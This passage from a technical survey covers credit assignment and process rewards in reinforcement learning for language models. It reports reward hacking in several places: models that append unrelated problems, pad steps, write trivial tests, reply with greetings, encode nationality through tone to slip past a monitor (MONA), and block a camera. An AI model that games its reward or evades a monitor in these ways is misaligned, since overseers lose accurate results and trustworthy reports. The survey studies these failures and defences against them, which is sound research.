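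Their ablation separates the benefit of the extra attempts from that of comparing siblings. With a budget of four, branching but comparing only across the whole group gave 33.8%, two points above ordinary GRPO. Adding the comparison within each tree gave another three points. The gain was divided the same way with a budget of eight.

Training with comparisons only within trees collapsed at the smaller budget, because each tree had only three attempts and the average used as a baseline was very noisy. With seven attempts per tree, the same method reached 34.6%. Comparison across trees is therefore a useful backup when there are few siblings.

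Later papers that used Tree-GRPO as a baseline found it less reliable. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Tree-GRPO beat GRPO by 14 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only matched it with a 7-billion-parameter model, and it used more tokens in both cases. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Tree-GRPO at 39.8% on multi-hop questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, below GRPO's 44.5%. Both teams were promoting rival methods and may not have tuned Tree-GRPO well. A stronger model may also gain less from random branches, because many of them repeat what it would have written anyway.

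### A baseline that leaves out the step itself

When a sibling group is small, each result has a large effect on the average it is compared with. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, compare each of K siblings only with the others:

credit of sibling k = Gₖ − (sum of the other siblings' results) / (K − 1)

Here Gₖ is the result of the attempt that continues from sibling k. For the four endings from the correct opening, each success gets 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, and the failure gets 0 − 1 = −1. If the average included the sibling's own result, these values would shrink to +0.25 and −0.75, which is (K − 1)/K of their correct size. With only two siblings, they would be halved.

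The leave-one-out credit is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the step's true advantage. The other siblings are independent draws from the same prefix, so their average result is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value. The team also proves that comparing siblings is less noisy than comparing K attempts that each start from the beginning:

variance with siblings = variance without − [K / (K − 1)] × variance of V

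V is the value of the prefix, which varies from one opening to another. In the fraction tree, results have a variance of 0.25. The openings' values, 0.75 and 0.25, have a variance of 0.0625, so comparing endings only within an opening removes a quarter of the variance in results. Branching helps most when earlier steps have largely decided the outcome. If the openings had values of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, it would remove 81% of the variance.

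The algorithm, BPO, runs one complete attempt, saves the environment's state at a few points, and tries alternative actions from each. The team compared it with GRPO and VinePPO on the shopping simulator WebShop, on ALFWorld, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.1% | 60.5% | 24.0% |
| *VinePPO* | 63.5% | 61.2% | 25.1% |
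| BPO | 67.8% | 66.4% | 29.8% |

These are averages over three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper is inconsistent about how it matched budgets. BPO's standard settings produce 13 attempts per task, compared with GRPO's eight, and even if BPO trained on only eight of them, it would still have to generate all 13. A separate test on WebShop is more convincing because both versions made about 13 attempts. The one without branching scored 62.4% and the one with four siblings per branch point scored 67.8%, so the extra attempts explain little of the gain.

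BPO also passes each comparison back to the steps before the branch point, reducing it by 5% per step. This is harder to justify. As stated in the variance proof, sibling credits average zero whether the prefix was good or bad, so they don't indicate whether an earlier step was good. Yet removing this feature lowered performance by about two points. Zhao, Chen and colleagues found the opposite with a different tree method. When they added credit from the branches to the steps before them, success on ALFWorld fell from 93.8% to 88.3%, and randomly shuffling those credits among the prefixes gave a similar result (87.5%).

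### Choosing where to branch

BPO branches where the model is least certain what to do next. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many options. In a test on WebShop, branching at the highest-entropy steps gave 67.8%, compared with 65.2% for evenly spaced branches, 64.5% for random ones and 60.8% for the lowest-entropy steps. When the model is nearly certain of its next action, the sibling branches are almost identical, so comparing them provides little information.

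High entropy doesn't guarantee a useful comparison, though, because the model may only be choosing between different wordings. Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, use entropy only to shortlist places to branch. They then choose those where another branch should most improve the estimate of the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model.

Their analysis splits the noise in that estimate into two parts. One comes from not having tried enough different next steps, and more branches reduce it. The other comes from chance events after a step, which more rollouts from the same step reduce. For a fixed computing budget, the best number of rollouts from a step is proportional to:

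w × ‖ψ‖ × σ / √c

- w is the weight that the step has in training.
- ‖ψ‖ is how strongly a change to the model would affect the step's probability.
- σ is the standard deviation of the results that follow the step.
- c is the cost of one rollout.

If rollouts from one step take four times as much compute as those from another, and everything else is equal, the first step should get half as many. A step that always leads to the same result needs no repeat rollouts. In practice, the software has to estimate the compute per rollout and the variation in results from a few trial branches, which provide very little information if nearly every attempt fails.

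The team tested the method on the word-guessing game Wordle with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model won 85.0% of games with this method, compared with 82.5% with entropy-based branching, 80.5% with evenly distributed branching and 79.0% with GRPO. These are averages of only two training runs, so the order of the tree methods is uncertain. On mathematics problems, the tree methods outperformed GRPO, but the choice of branch points made no clear difference. Fixing a programming error that had applied credit to the wrong part of the text had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on one problem set from 54.7% to 78.1%.

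Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model choose the place. Their method, PROVER, works in three stages:

1. A judge model compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task and picks out up to four consecutive actions that may have made the difference.
2. The software restores the environment to its state just before those actions and runs eight continuations, then does the same from just after them.
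3. If the success rate is higher after the actions, the software adds the difference to their ordinary GRPO credit.

For example, if two of eight continuations succeed when started before the actions and six of eight succeed when started after them, each token in those actions gets an extra +0.5. The judge only chooses which actions to evaluate, and the change in success rate sets the size of the bonus. *VinePPO* also compares states before and after actions, but it does so throughout the attempt instead of at one place.

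The next table gives average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task for two sizes of Qwen model. SPO-tree uses a fixed branching pattern.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| SPO-tree | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra attempts alone didn't help GRPO, so PROVER's gain comes from how it used them. Choosing the actions at random removed the gain, and the larger model then averaged 59.7%, about the same as with GRPO. On the search task, randomly chosen actions raised the estimated success rate in 19.5% of cases, while actions chosen by a judge model did so in 59% to 72%, depending on the judge. The researchers repeated the evaluations three times but don't report repeated training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

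PROVER only partly fixes GRPO's flaw. It adds credit only within successful attempts, so the good early steps of a failed attempt still lose probability. It also ignores negative estimates, so noise can only add credit. For example, some actions may have no effect, with the model succeeding half the time both before and after them. About 40% of the time, the eight continuations sampled after those actions will still have more successes than the eight sampled before, and the actions will get a bonus.

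### Branching with an action that has already worked

A tree gives no signal if every attempt fails, which is common on hard tasks. TriGRPO, a method by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, makes more use of the few successes. When an attempt reaches a state that a successful attempt at the same task also reached, but is about to take a different action, the software creates a branch that takes the successful attempt's action. The model then continues that branch on its own.

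The team proves that, on average, this replacement can't lower the chance of success. The expected gain is the variance of the possible actions' values divided by their mean. With the values and frequencies given earlier for steps A, B and C, the mean is 0.70 and the variance is 0.096. Copying a step from a successful solution therefore raises the expected chance of success by 0.14, to 0.84. The proof requires the two states to match in everything that affects what happens next.

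The branch's credit is its result minus the result of the attempt it split from, and can be 1, 0 or −1. The model learns the copied action itself by imitation, because it didn't choose that action. The method also compares attempts that the model starts by itself with past results on the same task and similar tasks. This comparison can give a signal even when every current attempt ends the same way.

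| Version, with a 3-billion-parameter model | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Full TriGRPO | 93.8% |
| Without credit from branches | 89.8% |
| Without the comparison with past results | 81.9% |
| GRPO | 72.9% |

The comparison with past results contributed about three times as much as the credit from branches, so most of TriGRPO's large lead over GRPO is not evidence for comparing siblings. Branch credit added four points, or about five of the 128 test tasks, and the scores come from the checkpoint that did best on those same tasks.

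### Siblings that aren't a fair sample

A comparison between two steps that share a prefix may be unfair if the software branched at that point because of what one of the steps contained. Many adaptive methods generate an attempt, find a step to which the model assigned a low probability, and then sample an alternative to it. Only the original step in such a pair was selected for its low probability.

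Suppose the software branches after "5x = 2(3x − 7)" only when the model has written step B, an unlikely and mistaken step with a value of 0.10. New siblings drawn from the same point have an average value of 0.70, which is the true value of the prefix. Averaging step B with one new sibling therefore gives an estimate of 0.40 on average, which is too low. If the software uses step B alone as the baseline, a new sibling with a value of 0.70 gets a credit of +0.60 when it should get zero.

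Fu and colleagues found this effect in search agents. Steps that the software selected for being surprising scored 0.076 lower on average than new siblings from the same prefix, on a scale where rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The average difference between two new siblings was only 0.001. A rule that selected promising steps would cause the opposite error, with the selected steps scoring higher than new siblings.

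The SIPO method draws two new siblings at each chosen point instead of one and branches at half as many points, so the total stays at 22 attempts per question. It also adjusts each selected step's score based on how highly the step ranked for surprise and how strongly surprise was associated with results in the previous batch. A third change keeps the selection rule consistent as the model's probabilities shift during training.

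With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three changes together raised accuracy on multi-hop questions from 43.0% to 46.6%. The score adjustment added 1.8 points when applied after the other two changes, but only 0.4 by itself. But the starting version did worse than ordinary GRPO, and each result comes from one training run. SIPO beat AT²PO, the strongest earlier tree method in the paper, by 0.75 points on this model and about 1.4 points on two others.

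An unlikely step's result is still a fair sample of what that step leads to, and only the average for the prefix is distorted. SIPO's adjustment also changes the step's own score, which is questionable because it gives a bad step more credit than its results justify.

### Extra time and saved states

Sharing prefixes can reduce the number of tokens generated per update but make the update take longer. On ALFWorld, Jung and colleagues found that SPO-tree generated about 35% fewer tokens per update than GRPO but took more than twice as long, probably because it had to branch in sequence and restore saved states. PROVER generated 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO, and its updates took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on the search task.

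He, Chen and colleagues report much lower overheads. Saving a state took 42 milliseconds in WebShop and 1.9 seconds in the software environment, where one attempt takes about three minutes. BPO matched GRPO's final score on the software tasks in 47.6 hours, compared with 74.1 hours for GRPO.

These methods all require software that can return to an earlier point. A written solution is easy to resume because its state is just the text so far. A simulated shop or a software project in a container can be saved and restored. An agent that has sent an email or placed a real order can't try a different action from the same state, and a live website may have changed by the time the agent returns. Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TriGRPO needs an environment that it can reset and states that it can match exactly.

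GiGPO, which several of these papers use as a baseline, gets comparisons without extra attempts or saved states. It compares the actions that different attempts took when they happened to reach the same state, so it depends on states recurring. In the PROVER experiments, it beat GRPO by 1.5 points with the smaller model and matched it with the larger one.

*LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with text. It takes the same eight answers that GRPO would sample and looks for places where the model wrote an unlikely word. At up to two of these places, it groups the answers whose text is identical up to that point. Each group's average score estimates the value of the shared text. Each span of text then gets credit for how much its group's average exceeds the overall average, plus how much that group's average exceeds the previous group's.

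The method beat GRPO in every matched comparison on spoken question answering and speech translation, without extra sampling. Allowing more than two places made the results worse, perhaps because some groups were then too small to give reliable averages.

These tasks suit the method because answers to the same recording often begin with the same words. In the experiments, 90% of the useful shared openings ended within the first 14 to 39 tokens, depending on the task and model. Mathematical solutions can run to thousands of tokens and often diverge within the first line, so they may have few exact matches at the later steps where credit is hardest to assign. Gerogiannis and colleagues didn't test the method on long reasoning.

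## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against step scores?

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the solutions to produce more of whatever the scorer overrates. The reward keeps rising while the solutions get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose that one solution in 1,000 contains an odd pattern that a scorer wrongly rates at 1, while ordinary solutions get 0.5. In best-of-8, the pattern appears in fewer than 1% of batches, so it has little effect. In training with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each solution's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the penalty's weight, as in the derivation of DPO. With β = 0.05, the odd solutions' probability relative to ordinary ones rises by a factor of about 22,000, and they become 96% of what the model writes. Real training stops short of that optimum, but often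 uses a much weaker penalty, such as β = 0.001.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it both to select solutions and to reward a model during training. When the PRM chose one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But when they used the sum of its step scores as a reward, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

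Scorers that rank solutions about equally well can also differ greatly as training rewards. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of step scorer. When the scorers chose from 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, their choices were correct between 54.6% and 56.6% of the time. When they were used as training rewards with no check on the answer, the resulting models averaged between 36.6% and 48.5% on six benchmarks.

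### What each rule for combining scores rewards

Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, so the third is probably a mistake. The model could correct the third step and raise that step's score to 0.9. It could also leave the mistake and add five trivial lines that score 0.95 each, or stop after the second step.

| Rule | Original | Corrected | Padded | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
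| Sum | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.75 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

None of these rules makes correcting the mistake the single best option. The sum is far higher for padding. The mean and the lowest score are the same for stopping early as for correcting the mistake, and the product is higher, even though stopping early leaves the solution without an answer.

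Multiplying step scores together penalises longer solutions, even when the extra steps are legitimate. At 0.98 per step, the score falls from 0.82 for ten steps to 0.67 for twenty. This is a minor problem when ranking finished solutions, but in training it steadily pushes the model to write fewer steps.

An early report of these problems, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), found that models trained on step scores produced nonsense or unnecessary steps. It proposed two changes to the reward, called Clip and Delta. Clip is meant to stop the model from exploiting the scorer, and Delta keeps the total reward bounded.

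### Appended problems, extra steps and single steps

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) documented three exploits, each under a different reward design. To label steps without an answer key, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. They trained 14-billion-parameter scorers on these labels and used their scores as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

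The simplest reward was 1 if the scorer's final verdict on a solution was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". Within 50 to 100 training steps, the average reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME fell almost to zero. The model had learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, the scorer gave full marks to an answer about how many minutes a walk takes. The correct answer is 204, but the model answered 2.5, a walking speed from the middle of the calculation, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2.

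This exploit isn't specific to step-level scoring. An ORM trained in the same project also collapsed, although not until about step 400. The team prevented it with format rules that allow one answer section, one boxed answer and nothing afterwards.

The second reward included the step verdicts directly:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

This formula deducts 0.08 for one wrong step in five but only 0.01 for one in forty, so the model learned to write more steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify these small differences when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict. On one problem about number bases, the model's solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at step 270. Both versions were correct, but the longer one used separate steps to state that each of two numbers was written in base b.

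Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions also grew longer under Selective Advantage, a method that gives no credit to correct steps in failed solutions or to wrong steps in successful ones. The scorer judged long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the method had little to filter out.

The third design had the opposite effect. Without a penalty, the model learned to put everything into a single step. Each of a solution's K steps received a reward of +1/K or −1/K, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one step could earn 1. The scorer still divided the text into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

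With the format rules in place, the model trained on the plain verdict averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training on checked answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Its lead over training on checked answers was only one question on each AIME, but averaging over 16 attempts per question gave a similar gap, about 45% to 41%. Random rewards produced no improvement.

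This good result isn't strong evidence for rewarding individual steps, because the reward was a single verdict on each solution. On a narrower set of three tests, the plain verdict reward scored 41.1%, the +1/K design 41.2% and Selective Advantage 44.0%. The mixture of verdict and step share scored lowest of the four.

The scorer that found errors most accurately also wasn't the best reward. It judged steps without explaining its verdicts and had an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 65.7 for a scorer that wrote a reason first. When used as rewards, the first gave 34.0% and the second gave 41.1%.

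### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues traced the early collapse of their training to summing the step scores. Their PRM gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and low scores to mistaken calculations. Training therefore made discussion more likely and calculation less likely, until the model talked about problems without solving them.

Their method, PURE, changes the return, which is the future reward that training credits to a step. In the padded solution above, the ordinary sum credits the mistaken third step with 4.95, because five high-scoring lines come after it. PURE gives 0.2 to each of the first three steps and nothing to the padding. In practice, it does this by rescaling each step score rᵢ before adding:

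rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With the team's setting of T = 0.1, the step scored 0.2 in the padded solution gets over 99% of the weight. The next table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. The last column shows results when only a tenth of the training problems had an answer key.

| Model | Before training | Checked answers | PURE, PRM only | PURE, PRM and some checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
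| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The runs with a PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy reached by training on checked answers. The five-point gain from combining both rewards on the last model is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one contest, AMC 2023.

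These scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't reflect the later failure of the PRM-only runs. On the Qwen2.5-Math models, the PRM's scores rose from about training step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The models had started to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. An ordinary PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless line can score well even if it is the whole reply. The lowest-score rule can't prevent this, since a solution with no difficult steps has no low scores.

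Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only experiment. When they also checked answers on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable with the new rule but still collapsed at step 25 with the ordinary sum.

Even the baseline can create a bad incentive. When the team subtracted the group's average step reward from every step, solutions with more steps had more subtracted in total, and the model learned to write one very long step. Averaging over tokens instead removed this bias.

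PURE also discards much of the detail in the step scores. Only the worst step determines the credit, so a later mistake lowers the credit for correct opening steps, much as it does in GRPO.

### Rewarding progress

A model can also exploit a reward for being in a good position. Setlur and colleagues added each step's value to the usual outcome-based reward. A step's value is the chance that a separate model, the prover, reaches the right answer from there. The trained model began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can usually solve a problem from a restatement, so the restatement had a high value even though it made no progress. One answer rephrased a question about choosing 4 people from 25, set up the correct formula and then gave 104,005 instead of 12,650. They saw similar behaviour in several training runs.

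Their remedy is to reward the change in the prover's chance of success, which is close to zero for a restatement. The credit for a step becomes:

Q(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a)

Q is the chance that the model being trained will succeed after the step, A_prover is the step's advantage under the prover, and α sets the weight of the second term. Setlur and colleagues report that, with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, this method achieved accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy.

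The prover has to be a different policy from the one in training. Policy-gradient training already uses the model's own advantages implicitly, so adding them again changes only the size of the update. A separate prover can credit a useful step even when the model goes on to fail. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes of model in training, although those models overtook it within a few updates.

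The method still needs known answers. Its main drawback is that it uses an extra model to predict the prover's advantages, and training can exploit that model's errors like any other scoring errors. Running new rollouts instead of training a predictor would avoid these errors but require more computation during training. The team also has no automatic way to choose a good prover as the main model improves.

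### Tying step scores to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues address padding and repetition with conditional reward modelling (CRM). For each step t, the scorer estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at that step, assuming it was on track before. Multiplying 1 − h(t) across all steps gives the estimated chance of a correct answer. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of that chance.

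For three steps with h values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5, the rewards are about −0.02, −0.02 and −0.69, which add up to −0.73, the logarithm of 0.48. A harmless extra line has an h near zero, so its reward is also near zero. This reward uses a product, but it should penalise legitimately long solutions less than separately trained step scores do, because the scorer is trained to make the product high whenever the final answer is right.

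In the team's experiments, training with ordinary PRMs made the model repeat itself at length. In one reply to a question about an arithmetic sequence, the model wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over before its text broke down into fragments. The next table shows the average of the scores the team reports on six benchmarks for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
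|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% |
| PURE, PRM only | 42.2% |
| Checked answers | 43.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% |
| CRM and checked answers | 49.7% |

Almost half of CRM's lead over checked answers comes from AIME 2024, where it scored 43.3%, compared with 30.0% for checked answers. Adding checked answers to CRM lowered its score to 33.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so solving a few more or fewer could noticeably change the averages.

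Using 1 − h(t) as the reward, without the logarithm, lowered the average to 36.8%, and taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores gave 35.3%. In both cases, the model's replies became very short. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so it removes the reward for padding but can favour short, evasive replies. CRM seems to avoid this because of both how its scorer was trained and how it calculates the reward.

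That training requires labels for the first error, which the team took from *Math-Shepherd*. When a CRM scorer trained without these labels was used to select solutions to MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 47.0% with 8 solutions to choose from but only 38.2% with 128, below the majority vote's 44.8%. Even best-of-N can exploit a poor scorer if there are enough solutions. With a tenth of the error labels, accuracy with 128 solutions was 47.6%, and with all the labels it was 56.6%.

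CRM is also not trained to detect trace errors. If a training solution has the right answer, Zhang and colleagues train the scorer to treat every step in it as sound. Training on the fraction solution with two cancelling sign errors would therefore push the scorer to accept both wrong lines.

### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

Making step rewards depend on the outcome is another way to stop a model from earning them for failed work. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation that runs the program and uses the result to decide whether to give the process reward for the reasoning. Under such a rule, a model earns nothing for an appended problem or a cheerful greeting unless it also succeeds at the original task.

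If only successful solutions get step rewards, correct steps in failed solutions get none, so step feedback can't help when every attempt fails. Tencent's VPPO does the opposite and uses its PRM only on failed solutions. Unlike the first approach, it therefore can't use step scores to favour successful solutions with better steps.

A model can exploit step scores even when its final answers are right, as another of Cheng and colleagues' runs illustrates. They combined PURE with checked answers and doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, some of the solutions that passed the answer check became long and highly repetitive. Training collapsed four steps later. A rule that gives step rewards only when the answer is right would have rewarded those solutions too.

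The team tried giving no reward to solutions in which a program detected repeated text. This didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the program missed. The PRM didn't penalise this kind of repetition either, because its training data didn't include any.

### Using scores only to choose branches

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, take step scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PATR, uses them to decide which unfinished attempts deserve more computation:

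1. An agent starts four attempts at a software task.
2. After every 13 turns, a scorer rates the attempts still in progress.
3. The two best attempts each split into two continuations, while the others normally carry on.
4. The software stops an attempt if its score is more than 0.5 below the median or it repeats the same action six times.
5. Training uses ordinary GRPO with rewards for the outcome of the task.

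A model trained this way can't earn reward just by writing steps that the scorer rates highly. On SWE-bench Verified, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 27.2% of the issues after training with PATR and a PRM, compared with 22.2% after ordinary GRPO. Branching at random gave 24.8%, so the scorer accounts for about half of the gain, or 12 of the 500 issues. This advantage is fragile, since the team tried five other settings for the tree on the same issues and three did worse than random branching.

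The scorer was more useful where it had reliable information. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the scorer measured the shortest remaining route to the goal. The smallest model succeeded 75.8% of the time with this guidance and 56.3% with random branching. For a larger model, the difference was only 1.6 points.

PATR cannot reward a good step directly. Its training group is also a biased sample of what the model would do, because attempts that the scorer rates highly get extra continuations. The scorer can still influence the reward indirectly, because the method keeps stopped attempts as examples of failure. If the scorer stops an attempt that would have succeeded, the model learns to avoid a good approach. Dropping the stopped attempts removes this risk, but it lowered the success rate to 25.8%.

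### New subjects and stronger models

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists distribution shift, a mismatch between the solutions a scorer was trained on and those it has to score, as one cause of reward hacking. Training a model against the scorer can create this shift even when the problems stay the same. For example, the greetings that Cheng and colleagues' PRM wrongly scored highly were unlike the worked solutions it was trained on.

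A new subject makes the shift larger. Li and colleagues warn that the PRM they used on software tasks may favour actions that produce longer responses, which could lead PATR to expand the wrong attempts. CRM did well at choosing answers in biology, business, history and physics, but its developers had first retrained it on step labels from many subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether a scorer trained only on mathematics would transfer. It also involved no reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues tested their rewards only on mathematics.

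Stronger models' longer solutions are also a problem, because the ScalePRM scorer was already missing errors when solutions reached a few dozen steps. But a weaker scorer can still be useful. Setlur and colleagues used the same prover throughout training and still saw gains after the model had become stronger than the prover. Their prover only had to succeed more often after good steps than after bad ones, which is easier than judging every step of a better model's work.

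Cheng and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so even the combinations that stayed stable might fail in a longer run.

Several teams suggest updating the scorer as the model changes, which PRIME does using checked answers. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues' comparison, PRIME averaged 44.5%, less than one percentage point above training on the checked answers alone.

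## Does rewarding steps make reasoning easier to oversee?

Blank replies and repeated text are easy to notice, but flawed work that looks good is harder to oversee. Some researchers favour step feedback mainly because of such work.

### Tasks with no usable outcome

Stuhlmüller and Byun made this argument in 2022 for Ought, the organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit. They place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers adjust an outcome-based system until its final results score well, whereas they build a process-based system from steps that people understand, and supervise each step directly.

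Their first reason for preferring process is that many important tasks have no outcome to learn from. Training a model on the 30-year effects of a policy would mean waiting 30 years. Yet people often trust work before they see any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought's example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, discards studies that are biased or cover the wrong people, and summarises the rest. Someone else can check each step without knowing whether the supplements will help.

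The second reason is that a model can game a measure of outcomes, because such measures don't fully separate outcomes that are good from those that only seem good. For a capable enough system, the easiest way to get a high score might be to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that produce the score.

This supports only some kinds of step feedback. Rollout labels require a known answer, which a 30-year forecast doesn't have, so people or models would have to judge its steps instead. Ought also wants each component of a system to have a role that people can understand separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun regard any neural network as partly outcome-based, because training adjusts its internal parts to whatever makes the whole network perform well. A network trained with step labels is still partly outcome-based in this sense, because the labels apply to the text it writes and not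 to its internal parts.

They also concede that past experience favors end-to-end training. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems, then replaced them with networks trained end to end, which worked much better. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that made its parts harder to understand. One reader replied that the people running it would face strong pressure to make those changes anyway. Another comment on Ought's post suggests spending limited human supervision on specifying the outcome better. That is good advice for mathematics, where a program can check answers, but it doesn't help much with the 30-year forecast.

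### The alignment claims in the MATH study

Lightman and colleagues claim that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, because it encourages models to follow a process that people approve of. They also call it inherently safer, because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of using outcomes as a proxy for it. They say their results show a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance that developers lose by choosing a safer method, so a negative one means the safer method performs better.

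The experiments don't test the first two claims. The researchers trained only scorers, so they couldn't observe whether step rewards make a model's own reasoning clearer or safer, and they didn't measure interpretability or safety in any other way. They cite Ought's argument for the safety claim. A PRM does help a reader directly, since a low score shows which line needs checking.

The PRM chose more right answers than the ORM, which supports the part of the third claim about performance, but step scores have had mixed results as training rewards. Lightman and colleagues say they don't know how far their findings extend beyond mathematics.

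Other studies come closer to testing whether training can make reasoning easier to check. Uesato and colleagues found fewer trace errors with some forms of step feedback. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions to grade-school problems that people or a weaker model could check. The solutions became easier to follow than those of a model trained only to be correct, but accuracy fell modestly, so the alignment tax was positive.

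### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that step rewards alone don't remove the incentive to cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. A model can therefore learn steps that look good and also set up an undeserved reward later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes the credit for the action at step i:

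ordinary credit = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA credit = rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval)

T is the last step. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without observing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can tell in advance why each action is useful.

In the first of three test environments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Suppose trivial tests and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and the code then earns 1.0 on the trivial tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the trivial tests with 1.1 and the thorough ones with 0.7. MONA credits both with 0.1, so it doesn't favor trivial tests.

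With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on hidden tests. Both models received the same step rewards, so the difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell Gemini to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

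In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the penalty, but it conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and stressed how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

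The monitor doesn't seem to have caused Gemini to leave out nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left it out. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

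MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer has ideal foresight, but that is a demanding condition. It is also hard to judge the size of this drawback from their language-model experiments, because the extra reward that agents missed under MONA came from cheating.

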